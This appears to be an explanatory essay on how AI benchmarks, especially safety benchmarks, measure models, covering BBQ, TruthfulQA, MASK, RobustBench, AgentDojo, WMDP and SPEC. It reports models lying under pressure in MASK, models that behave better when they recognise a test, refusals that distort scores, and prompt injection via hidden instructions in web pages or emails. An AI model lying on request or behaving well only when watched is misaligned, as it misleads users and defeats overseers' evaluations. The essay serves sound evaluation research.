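One of these is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, probably partly because the score also includes control questions, where the text does give the answer. *Safetywashing* had found a correlation of 0.77 with capability for those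 questions alone. BBQ accuracy was still the only bias score, or one of two, that developers reported for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark valid either. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks for refusal, or two for bias, often ranked models in unrelated or opposite orders. They don't blame bad construction, because "bias" may cover several different things. If it does, a developer who reports one bias score has said little about the other kinds of bias.

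Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a refusal score by making a model refuse more requests of every kind. Refusals can also distort other tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions, and the scoring counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low WMDP score can therefore mean either that a model lacks dangerous knowledge or that it has the knowledge but refuses to provide it. Only a lack of knowledge would still protect people if someone bypassed the refusals.

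How a benchmark is scored matters too. Knowing whether two benchmarks both used a language model as a judge was more useful for predicting how similarly they ranked models than knowing whether they claimed to measure the same thing. Some of the earlier difference between jailbreak tests and capability benchmarks may therefore come from scoring, since the jailbreak tests need a judge and most capability benchmarks have fixed answers. Scoring can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench uses a judge and its scores closely track capability, while the sycophancy test is multiple choice and its scores tend to fall as capability rises.

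### TruthfulQA

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions cover subjects on which many people hold false beliefs. One question is about cracking your knuckles a lot, which people may wrongly think causes arthritis. A model trained on what people write online can easily learn such myths along with the facts.

At first, larger models did worse on TruthfulQA. A language model learns to continue text the way people would, and a larger one does this more faithfully, so it was more likely to repeat a popular misconception that a small model may not have learned. TruthfulQA looked like an ideal safety benchmark because building bigger models seemed to make the problem worse.

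The trend later reversed. By 2024 the correlation between TruthfulQA's multiple-choice score and capability was 0.81 for chat models and 0.70 for base models, so chat training can't be the only reason for the reversal. A more capable model has presumably learned both the myth and the correction, and can tell which one to give.

Developers seem to have largely stopped reporting TruthfulQA for new models. Desai and colleagues checked 11 major releases between April 2025 and March 2026 for the benchmarks in their study and list TruthfulQA for none of them. They group it with MMLU as a test of knowledge. Developers probably stopped reporting it because it adds little to a general knowledge test and because its answers have been public for years, so models may have trained on them.

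TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are true, not whether the model says what it believes. A model that sincerely repeats a myth gets the question wrong, but one that knows the facts gets it right even if it would readily deceive someone in another situation. Developers often blurred this distinction between accuracy and honesty. In 2023, for example, Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide accurate and factual information.

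### MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as *Safetywashing*, tried to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It compares what a model says under pressure with what the same model says when it has no reason to lie.

Each of its 1,500 examples is built around a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

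1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie. It might have to write publicity for a client who wants people to think there is almost no poverty.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers neutral questions about the same fact. There are three direct questions and, for yes-or-no claims, two indirect ones. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A language model works out which version of the claim each response supports, and a program compares them.

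A model lies if its statement contradicts its belief, and it is inaccurate if its belief contradicts the facts. A model can therefore be honest but inaccurate, or lie despite having accurate beliefs.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure, including requests to invent statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to stand by an earlier lie.

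Among the ten models in MASK's main ranking, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. So MASK's honesty scores don't rise with general ability the way TruthfulQA scores do.

The scoring may work against larger models, so the negative correlation doesn't prove that they are less honest. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, and a model can't lie where it has no consistent belief. If a weak model has a consistent belief in 50 of 100 examples, a strong one has a consistent belief in 90, and each lies in half of those, the weak model scores 75 and the strong one 55, although they lie equally often when they have a belief. Larger models do give consistent answers more often. *The MASK Benchmark*,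 a post by the team on the Alignment Forum, reports that other versions of the measure gave weaker correlations, though still negative ones. The team is confident only that honesty doesn't improve with scale.

Evasive answers also count as not lying. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.4 includes many cases where the model was evasive or had no clear belief.

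Two checks suggest that the scoring mostly works. When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic result 86.4% of the time. When the team later removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its reply matched the scoring in 83.6% of the clear cases. Disagreements are frequent enough that small gaps between models mean little.

It is debatable whether all of this is lying. A model that writes misleading publicity on request is also following instructions, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it intends to deceive anyone. Instead, the team built that intent into the scenarios by choosing texts, such as press statements, that could plausibly mislead a real audience. The team considers the model's behavior dishonest, but readers who think of the model as a ghostwriter may see it as obedience. The result is still useful to anyone who needs to know whether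 a model will put false claims into such a text.

MASK can also detect a safety improvement in a model of fixed size, unlike a score that mainly follows ability. An instruction to be honest raised the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.2 points and that of Llama 2 13B by 8.8. Training that pushed the models' internal activity towards patterns associated with honesty added 6.6 and 13.1 points, respectively.

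### What safety benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 use prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests, to test for known problems. Another 33 search for new examples of problems that researchers already expect. Only two look for kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. The reviewers acknowledge that the exact counts depend on their judgement, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

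About two thirds of the benchmarks use a single prompt and response, so they miss harm that develops over a long conversation. Most (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less serious harm, and the dividing lines are well justified in 14 of those. Benchmarks that ignore severity can count a rude joke and instructions for a weapon as one failure each.

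Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. A model that complies with 2% of harmful requests of one type and 10% of another can still give more harmful answers of the first type. If the first type makes up one in 100 requests and the second makes up one in 10,000, the model will give 200 harmful answers of the first type per million requests and ten of the second.

Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation for teenagers who ask chatbots about mental health. In conversations about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. They estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's total potential harm was about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate relies on rough assumptions and on a model judge that gave exactly the same rating as an expert on 77% of only 30 answers,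 but it illustrates how two models with equal scores can have very different effects.

Few benchmark makers have compared safety scores with behaviour in ordinary use, so there is little evidence about how well the scores predict it. A notable exception, according to Yu and colleagues, is MEDFAIR, which links fairness measures to established measures of clinical performance. Many benchmark papers don't even estimate how much of a difference between scores is due to chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 papers on language model benchmarks of all kinds, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

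MLCommons, an industry consortium, ran into these problems with its own safety benchmark for chatbots. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) recounts that while preparing version 0.5, released in 2024, the makers realised it could give people a false sense of safety. They listed its faults and any fixes they had found. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on the faults for the next version, AILuminate, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate and self-harm. They kept finding new ways the benchmark could mislead people, and recorded them even when nobody had a remedy. AILuminate tests only single exchanges, so a good result can't rule out harm that builds up over a longer conversation.

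### Models that recognise a test

Another weakness of safety scores, which capability scores mostly don't share, is that a model can behave well in a test and differently elsewhere. Recognising an exam doesn't help a model solve a maths problem that is beyond it, but it can change how the model behaves, because behaving well in a test rarely requires any ability the model lacks. This doesn't require a plan to deceive, since training may have taught the model to be more careful with prompts that look like test questions.

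Suppose a model lies in 5% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 30% of all others. If it recognises 80% of a benchmark's questions as tests, its measured rate of lying is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. A more capable successor has the same two rates but recognises every question, so its measured rate falls to 5%. Both models still lie in 30% of comparable situations in real use, so the lower score reflects only a better ability to recognise tests.

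MASK uses pressure prompts written by people to reduce this risk. The prompts avoid names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe", which often appear in test material written by language models and can make a scenario look artificial. They also avoid silly requests, such as asking the model to say that the Moon is made of cheese. Realistic prompts should help, but 1,000 of the examples are public, and later models may have learned to recognise them.

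## Can benchmarks advance safety faster than they advance capability?

ImageNet and GLUE drew large numbers of researchers to the problems they measured, and a good safety benchmark might do the same for safety. Researchers have tested this idea longest on adversarial robustness, an image classifier's ability to withstand tiny changes to an image that are designed to fool it. Between 2018 and 2024 the best score on the main benchmark rose from 44% to 74%, and ordinary improvements in accuracy can't explain the rise. But the problem is still unsolved, and the benchmark's clear rules are hard to apply to chatbots.

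### The argument for safety metrics

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote its 2022 essay *Devising ML Metrics* with help from his colleague Thomas Woodside. The essay argues that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants more research on a safety problem has to define a score for it. A general fear that models will behave badly in unfamiliar situations is hard to work on. With a dataset of unfamiliar inputs and a scoring rule, a student can try an idea and find out the same day whether it helped.

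Hendrycks and Woodside also want researchers to measure what a safety method does to general ability. They worry that work done in the name of safety could mainly produce more powerful systems and bring the dangers closer. By their standard, a method deserves credit only for safety gains beyond those that usually come with greater ability. If each extra point of ability normally brings *b* points on a safety test, a method that adds ΔC to ability and ΔS to safety has a differential gain of

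$$D=\Delta S-b\,\Delta C$$

Suppose *b* is 0.5. A method that adds 4 points of ability and 3 of safety has a differential gain of 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. A method that adds 2 points of safety and doesn't change ability has a gain of 2, so it is better by this standard, although its users get a smaller improvement in safety.

One of their examples is anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data. Networks that do better on ImageNet usually do better at this too. But if the trend continued to perfect ImageNet accuracy, the detection score would reach only about 88 out of 100, so researchers have to work on anomaly detection directly.

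A strict version of this standard would rule out some useful work. Training chatbots on human preferences made them better assistants and also taught them to refuse many dangerous requests. A single paper rarely speeds up the field by much, so a small gain in capability can be worth accepting for a large gain in safety.

### Would developers build the tests anyway?

A hard public test can speed up capability gains, because developers can train on its tasks or on close imitations. For example, a test of whether an agent can finish a long job without doing damage also rewards agents for finishing long jobs.

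One reply is that developers would build their own tests if nobody else did. They clearly do so for abilities they can sell. OpenAI made GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified and paid for FrontierMath, so withholding a public test of maths or programming would probably have delayed the company very little, though smaller developers would have lost more.

Developers have much less commercial reason to test whether a model will lie on a client's behalf, so a public benchmark for this kind of lying adds more. It is also less likely to make models more capable.

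The same was true of adversarial robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls it a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". An ordinary network can classify 94.8% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, but an attacker can make it misclassify all of them with changes that people barely notice.

### How RobustBench scores a defence

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for networks designed to resist such attacks. In its best-known version, the attacker may change each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images that it classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit:

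$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, *f* the network and δ the attacker's change. The bracket is 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a single successful change makes the image count as a failure.

Nobody can compute this exactly. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can take up to 17 nearby levels, there are as many as $10^{3780}$ altered versions to check. Researchers instead run an attack that searches for a change that works, and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The search can miss changes that exist, so the measured score is at least as high as the true one. A defence can therefore get a good score by making the search fail, without making the network harder to fool.

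RobustBench therefore runs the same attack on every entry, independently of the people who built the entry. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced this attack, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. Three of them use the network's weights to find the most damaging changes to an image. The fourth uses only the network's outputs, which helps when a defence has made the weights misleading. AutoAttack has no settings to adjust, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing them badly.

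The leaderboard also excludes three kinds of defence that tend to block standard attacks without making a network much more robust, including networks that add randomness to their decisions. Croce and colleagues accept that this could bias the leaderboard against some good ideas, but they consider a reliable score more important than admitting every method.

### Defences that failed

Over 3,000 papers on adversarial attacks and defences had appeared by the time RobustBench launched, but readers often couldn't tell which defences worked. Almost every network tested with AutoAttack was less robust than its original paper had reported.

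Some of the differences were very large. The RobustBench leaderboard lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%, about the same as having no defence. Two of them had been published at leading conferences. Another defence, k-winners-take-all, had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and then to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues gave its fourth attack more attempts. Without a common attack, other researchers might have spent years building on these ideas.

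Defences can still do well against AutoAttack and badly against something else, so the leaderboard also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular network. Three entries add a new component to an existing robust network:

| Added component | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 record holder | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
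| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 network | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

Each component seemed to help against AutoAttack, but under the strongest known attack, each network did worse than it had without the component. The comparison may be slightly unfair, since the original networks might also lose points to an attack designed for them. But the most likely explanation is that the components made AutoAttack less effective, an example of Goodhart's law. RobustBench ranks entries by the lower of the two scores, so all three place below the networks they were built on.

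### How much progress was there?

These are the best scores by year, using the strongest known attack:

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The leading networks all use adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to make it misclassify them. Later teams improved the results with larger networks and far more training images, many of them synthetic.

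RobustBench can't have caused most of the rise. It opened in October 2020, the same month a team reported the 65.9% result, so almost three quarters of the gain since 2018 came before it existed. Researchers had already agreed informally on CIFAR-10 and the limit of 8, which may have been enough to focus their efforts. The leaderboard more clearly helped by establishing which gains were real. As of April 2026, it had no entry later than 2024.

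The record holder from 2024 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Training it on 300 million synthetic images took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, at least a fortieth of what the language model Llama 7B needed. The resulting model is still only moderately robust when sorting thumbnails into ten categories.

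Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much the method could improve with additional computing power. Their projections level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. The exact figure means little because it extends the trend a billionfold beyond the largest network they trained, but the projection is strong evidence that the field needs better methods.

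People also scored about 90% on the attacked images. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. One photograph of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. The study was small, but if it is right, the benchmark's real ceiling is about 90%, so the best network is about 16 points below the ceiling instead of 26.

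### What robustness cost

A network that resists attacks usually makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs. Robustness papers rarely report this comparison, so a company considering such a network can't easily see how much accuracy it would lose. Many companies face few such attackers and would have little reason to accept the loss.

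Other safety properties also got worse. Croce and colleagues found that most robust networks were badly underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network, though a simple correction removed much of the difference. Robust training also made networks worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of images. A team that looked only at the RobustBench score could therefore have made a system less safe in other ways.

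Adversarial robustness was still a success by Hendrycks and Woodside's standard. Ordinary networks became far more accurate without becoming robust, so the gains in robustness came from work on the problem itself. But the problem is narrow. A real attacker doesn't have to keep every change small, and could put a sticker on a road sign instead. Croce and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in actual use. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) also cautions against concentrating too heavily on one simplified version of robustness.

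The problem is harder to define for chatbots. Someone who wants help with a weapon can type anything, so there is no equivalent of the limit of 8, and no formula can decide whether the answer is harmful. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, by Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, points out that automatic attacks on image classifiers beat any that people could devise by hand, while the best attacks on language models often still came from people. A fixed program like AutoAttack would therefore miss many weaknesses. Scoring is also harder, because a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while letting through harmful answers that the judge fails to detect.

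Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of research could pass without meaningful progress. They are right that even the image problem is still largely unsolved, since the best network fails on a quarter of the images. But researchers know this because they had a score they could trust, and research on attacks against chatbots doesn't yet have one.

### Paying for better benchmarks

The Center for AI Safety offered prizes to encourage more safety benchmarks. Its SafeBench competition accepted work published after 25 March 2024 and closed to entries in February 2025. The AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that it attracted nearly a hundred submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them, with funding from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial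 progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score.

Three winners received $50,000 each. One was AgentDojo, which the company Invariant Labs built with ETH Zurich. It tests AI agents that are attacked while they work, for example through hidden instructions in a web page or email meant to take control of them. AgentDojo measures both whether the agent resists and whether it still does its job. This makes it harder for an agent that refuses to do anything to score well, and it lets researchers see whether a defence makes an agent more secure but less useful.

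SafeBench rewarded people for making benchmarks, not for improving scores on them. It drew nearly a hundred entries, which is a good response for the money, but some of those teams would surely have done the work anyway. ImageNet influenced computer vision because other teams spent years competing on it, and a prize for a benchmark's makers can't guarantee that others will use it that way.

### Tests that work as alarms

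Another first prize went to Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. According to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*, two Stanford research centres developed it, one for law and policy and the other for large AI models. Cybench is useful for safety because it can reveal that a model has become dangerous. But a higher score means that the model is better at hacking, so a rising top score isn't progress in safety.

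Developers can decide in advance that a model above a certain level of ability needs stronger safeguards, such as limits on who may use it. OpenAI has such levels for cybersecurity, and in 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra at the level it calls Critical. For this purpose it doesn't matter that a test's scores closely follow general ability, because the test is meant to detect when models become able enough to be dangerous.

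WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, can serve as an early warning. But an attacker needs more than knowledge, and a model can answer questions about hacking without being able to break into anything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model has to carry out an attack in many steps. They measure dangerous abilities much more directly, but take more work to build and run.

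Weak testing makes a model look safer than it is, just as a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. A capability score measures only what testers got the model to do, and better tools or more attempts might raise it. On ARC-AGI-3, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by about 37 points. If a warning threshold had been set between the two scores, the choice of harness would have determined whether the model reached it.

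Developers try to get the highest score they can on an ordinary leaderboard, but if a high score on one of these tests would delay a release, they have a reason to stop testing once they get a low one. They may even get a low score unintentionally, for example by testing a version of the model that refuses most of the questions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on WMDP.

WMDP can also be a target for safety research on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. A successful method lowers the WMDP score and leaves the score on a general test such as MMLU unchanged, which is the kind of differential gain that Hendrycks and Woodside want. A determined attacker still needs to test the result. Rando and colleagues note that people who can retrain a model have broken many defences meant to survive retraining.

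### Who gains from publishing?

SafeBench required entrants to publish their code and data by default. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* says the organisers would decide case by case whether to release data on dangerous capabilities.

Publishing a benchmark mainly helps people outside the big laboratories. They can check a developer's claims, test models that the developer has no interest in testing, and find mistakes in the questions. Safety researchers also need public data to develop methods such as unlearning. But developers can train on a public hacking test to make a model better at hacking, and a reader could learn something dangerous from a sufficiently detailed test of weapons knowledge. The public release of WMDP excludes sensitive material, which lowers that risk but also leaves out some of the knowledge that would matter most in a real attack.

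Keeping a test secret protects the public from dangerous details and keeps the questions out of training data, so the test's warnings are more likely to stay accurate. Secrecy also benefits a developer that would prefer not to be checked. If the company writes the test, runs it and keeps the questions secret, outsiders can't tell whether a good result means that the model is safe or that the test was easy. An independent body avoids most of this conflict of interest by holding the questions and publishing the results, as NIST did when it scored speech recognition systems for DARPA. However, it needs early access to the models, which usually only the developer can give.

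## How should one choose or build a benchmark?

The first thing to settle is what decision the result will inform, because different decisions need different tests.

| Decision | What the test has to get right | What matters less |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two methods | The order of similar systems | The exact scores |
| Tracking a field | Comparability from year to year | Small gaps between rivals |
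| Choosing a product | Resemblance to the buyer's own work | Popularity with researchers |
| Setting a safety limit | The score itself, under the strongest testing available | Which model ranks first |

An old benchmark with some wrong labels can still be useful for comparing two training methods, as long as the errors affect both about equally. It would be a poor basis for a safety limit, because the safest of five models may still be dangerous.

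Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing, in which you state the conclusion you want to draw, list the assumptions it needs, look for evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. One of their examples is WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts. An engineer can use its scores to see whether a new method predicts better. A government choosing a forecasting model also has to assume that the score reflects how much harm wrong forecasts do, but a missed storm may barely change the average error.

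Another of their examples is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict events in young people's lives. Every model did badly, and some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are simply unpredictable. The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because the sample may have been too small or the data may have left out something important.

### Does the score measure the claimed ability?

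For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned a contested concept, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

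The source of a benchmark's questions can limit what its scores measure. AIME is a school mathematics competition that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

One way to check whether a benchmark measures what it claims to is to compare its ranking of models with those from other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two patterns to look for. For example, rankings from different tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another (convergent validity) and agree less with rankings from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The bias benchmarks that ranked models in unrelated orders failed the check for convergent validity.

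Another check is to read 50 wrong answers. If many are correct but in the wrong format, the test is partly measuring formatting. Bean and colleagues applied their own advice to GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems, and found no error analysis in the original paper. They also noticed that a model can reason correctly and then make an arithmetic mistake, so they suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school maths, but want more justification before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning.

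### Are the answers right?

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both had serious errors despite expert review. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out that some questions also have no single right answer. For example, most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have counted burritos as sandwiches. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several inference datasets were significantly ambiguous. On such questions, a model can outscore people by learning the labellers' habits, as BERT seems to have done on GLUE's Quora questions.

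Two qualified people can check a benchmark for errors by answering 100 random questions without seeing the answer key, then investigating every mismatch. If they find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. The questions that the best systems get wrong are also worth checking, because faulty questions are more common among them.

### Is there headroom?

Before committing to a benchmark, one should run the best available system and a simple baseline on it. If the best system scores 88% and about 7% of the questions are faulty, the practical ceiling is near 93%, leaving about 5 points to gain instead of 12. For a published leaderboard, the saturation index gives a rough warning.

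The usual way to guarantee headroom is to keep only questions that a current model fails. Bowman and Dahl object that this rewards other models for being different from that model as well as for being better. In an extreme case, two models each answer 90% of questions correctly but never miss the same question. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first scores 0% and the second scores 100%.

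### Can the test separate the systems?

Suppose an old system is right on 80% of questions and a new one on 82%. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists. If each system answers its own random set of questions, each set needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.3076}{0.0004}\approx6{,}040$$

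Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection.

Giving both systems the same questions usually takes far fewer. A question that both get right, or both get wrong, doesn't help to tell them apart, so what matters is the share *D* of questions that exactly one system gets right. If Δ is the difference in accuracy, then

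$$n=\frac{7.85\,(D-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

For a 2-point difference, this gives:

| Questions that exactly one system gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 780 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 20% | 3,920 |
| 30.8% | 6,040 |

The last row applies when the two systems' mistakes are unrelated. Two versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so they belong nearer the top of the table. A pilot with a few hundred questions gives a rough estimate of *D*.

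A simple way to compare two systems is to count the questions that only one of them answers correctly. Suppose there are 195 such questions in a test of 1,950. If the systems were equally good, each would be right on about half of the 195, with a standard error of about 7. If the new system is right on 117 and the old one on 78, the result is 2.8 standard errors from an even split, which is good evidence that the new system is better.

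Bowman and Dahl say that a few thousand questions are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. This is true if both systems answer the same questions and exactly one is right on about 5% of them, in which case 3,920 questions are enough. With separate questions, each system would need about 24,600. They also say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes a hundred times as much data. The formula for separate questions gives about 300,000 per system, which is only 12 times as many, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. That is still more than most teams can afford. They estimate that a dataset of 500,000 simple examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

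All these figures assume that the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same paragraph are worth less than ten about different ones.

### Is the human baseline fair?

ImageNet's best-known human score came from one practised annotator, and GLUE's came from workers who had seen 20 practice examples per task. Before relying on a human score, one should find out who the people were, how they prepared, and whether the score comes from one person or a majority vote. The people should also have had the same questions, instructions and tools as the system.

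A team comparing two training methods may not need a human score. A company that wants to know whether a system can do its accountants' work needs one, and that score should come from accountants using their usual software.

### Who holds the test data?

Above all, one should find out whether the developer of any system in the comparison could have seen the questions. If the answers are public, one should write new questions of the same kind and compare scores on the old and new sets, as was done with GSM1k.

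Benchmark builders can keep part of the benchmark private from the start. They can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in every public file so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) recommends this but notes that nobody can force developers to filter them out.

### What does the metric ignore?

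Two systems can have the same score even though you would refuse to use one of them. It might be too slow, make rarer but much worse mistakes, or work badly for some groups of people. A benchmark should include a separate measure for any such problem.

Publishing an extra measure doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. SuperGLUE's organisers made teams run a gender bias test before they could see their other results. Bowman and Dahl found that a large majority of the papers reporting SuperGLUE scores left out the bias result. They suggest that a leaderboard could show only a single score combining performance and bias, so that papers can't report one without the other.

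### Who maintains it, and what if everyone optimises it?

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) has dealt with these two problems for longer than any organisation in machine learning. It is a non-profit consortium of computer companies, universities and researchers that has published tests of processor speed since the late 1980s.

Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, retell the history of the SPEC benchmark from a talk by John Mashey, who helped create it. In the 1980s, buyers compared computers using small artificial programs such as Dhrystone. Marketing staff asked engineers to add instructions to their chips just to make Dhrystone run faster, and the engineers hated it. The owner of a Silicon Valley bar told them to come up with something better. Engineers from rival companies met there and found that they were all testing with much the same real programs but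 different inputs. Agreeing on the inputs saved everyone work.

To people who object that the companies are policing themselves, Mashey replies, "Nobody is better than a fox at keeping other foxes from eating the hens." The argument is good where rivals can check each other's results, but it would be weaker for a safety test if all the companies benefited from an easy test.

SPEC's processor test uses real applications, including a weather model and a video compressor. For each program, it divides the time on a fixed reference machine by the time on the machine being tested. It then combines the *n* ratios $r_i$ with a geometric mean:

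$$\text{score}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}$$

An ordinary average of ratios can give contradictory results. Suppose machine B is twice as fast as A on one program and half as fast on another. With A as the reference, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, so B looks 25% faster. With B as the reference, A looks 25% faster. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases.

Church and Alonso want language benchmarks to use geometric means too, with human performance as the reference. This would help less than it did for processors. A model that goes from 96% to 98% accuracy halves its errors, but the ratio of the two scores is only 1.02. A geometric mean also doesn't make a ranking robust. In one set of SuperGLUE results, people beat the best model on four of the eight tasks, but the model was ahead overall. Leaving out one unusual task put people ahead, whichever kind of mean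 Church and Alonso used.

SPEC expects companies to optimise for its test, so it tries to make the optimisation useful. According to ServeTheHome, companies may improve their compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code, only if the changes also help a wider class of programs. Tom's Hardware reports that SPEC in effect invalidated more than 2,600 published results because an Intel compiler had broken this rule. The rule didn't prevent the violation, but SPEC could respond because it had the authority to act and a record of which compiler each result had used.

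It also publishes "base" scores, which allow limited tuning, and "peak" scores, which allow more. AI benchmarks could likewise publish scores under two sets of rules for harnesses, as the two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

SPEC replaces its whole CPU benchmark every few years. The earlier versions are CPU 89, 92, 95, 2000, 2006 and 2017, and heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* reports that the 2026 version has 52 component tests, up from 43. SPEC set 17 November 2026 as the retirement date for the 2017 version, and anyone who publishes a result from that version afterward has to disclose that it has been retired. Replacing the benchmark breaks continuity, because SPEC says that scores from different versions can't be converted into one another.

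BenchCouncil, another benchmarking organisation, argues that SPEC's test leaves too many system settings open. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report a 74-fold difference in performance on a single processor in *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes*. SPEC (2024) itself tells buyers that the best test is their own application with their own workload, though this is often impractical.

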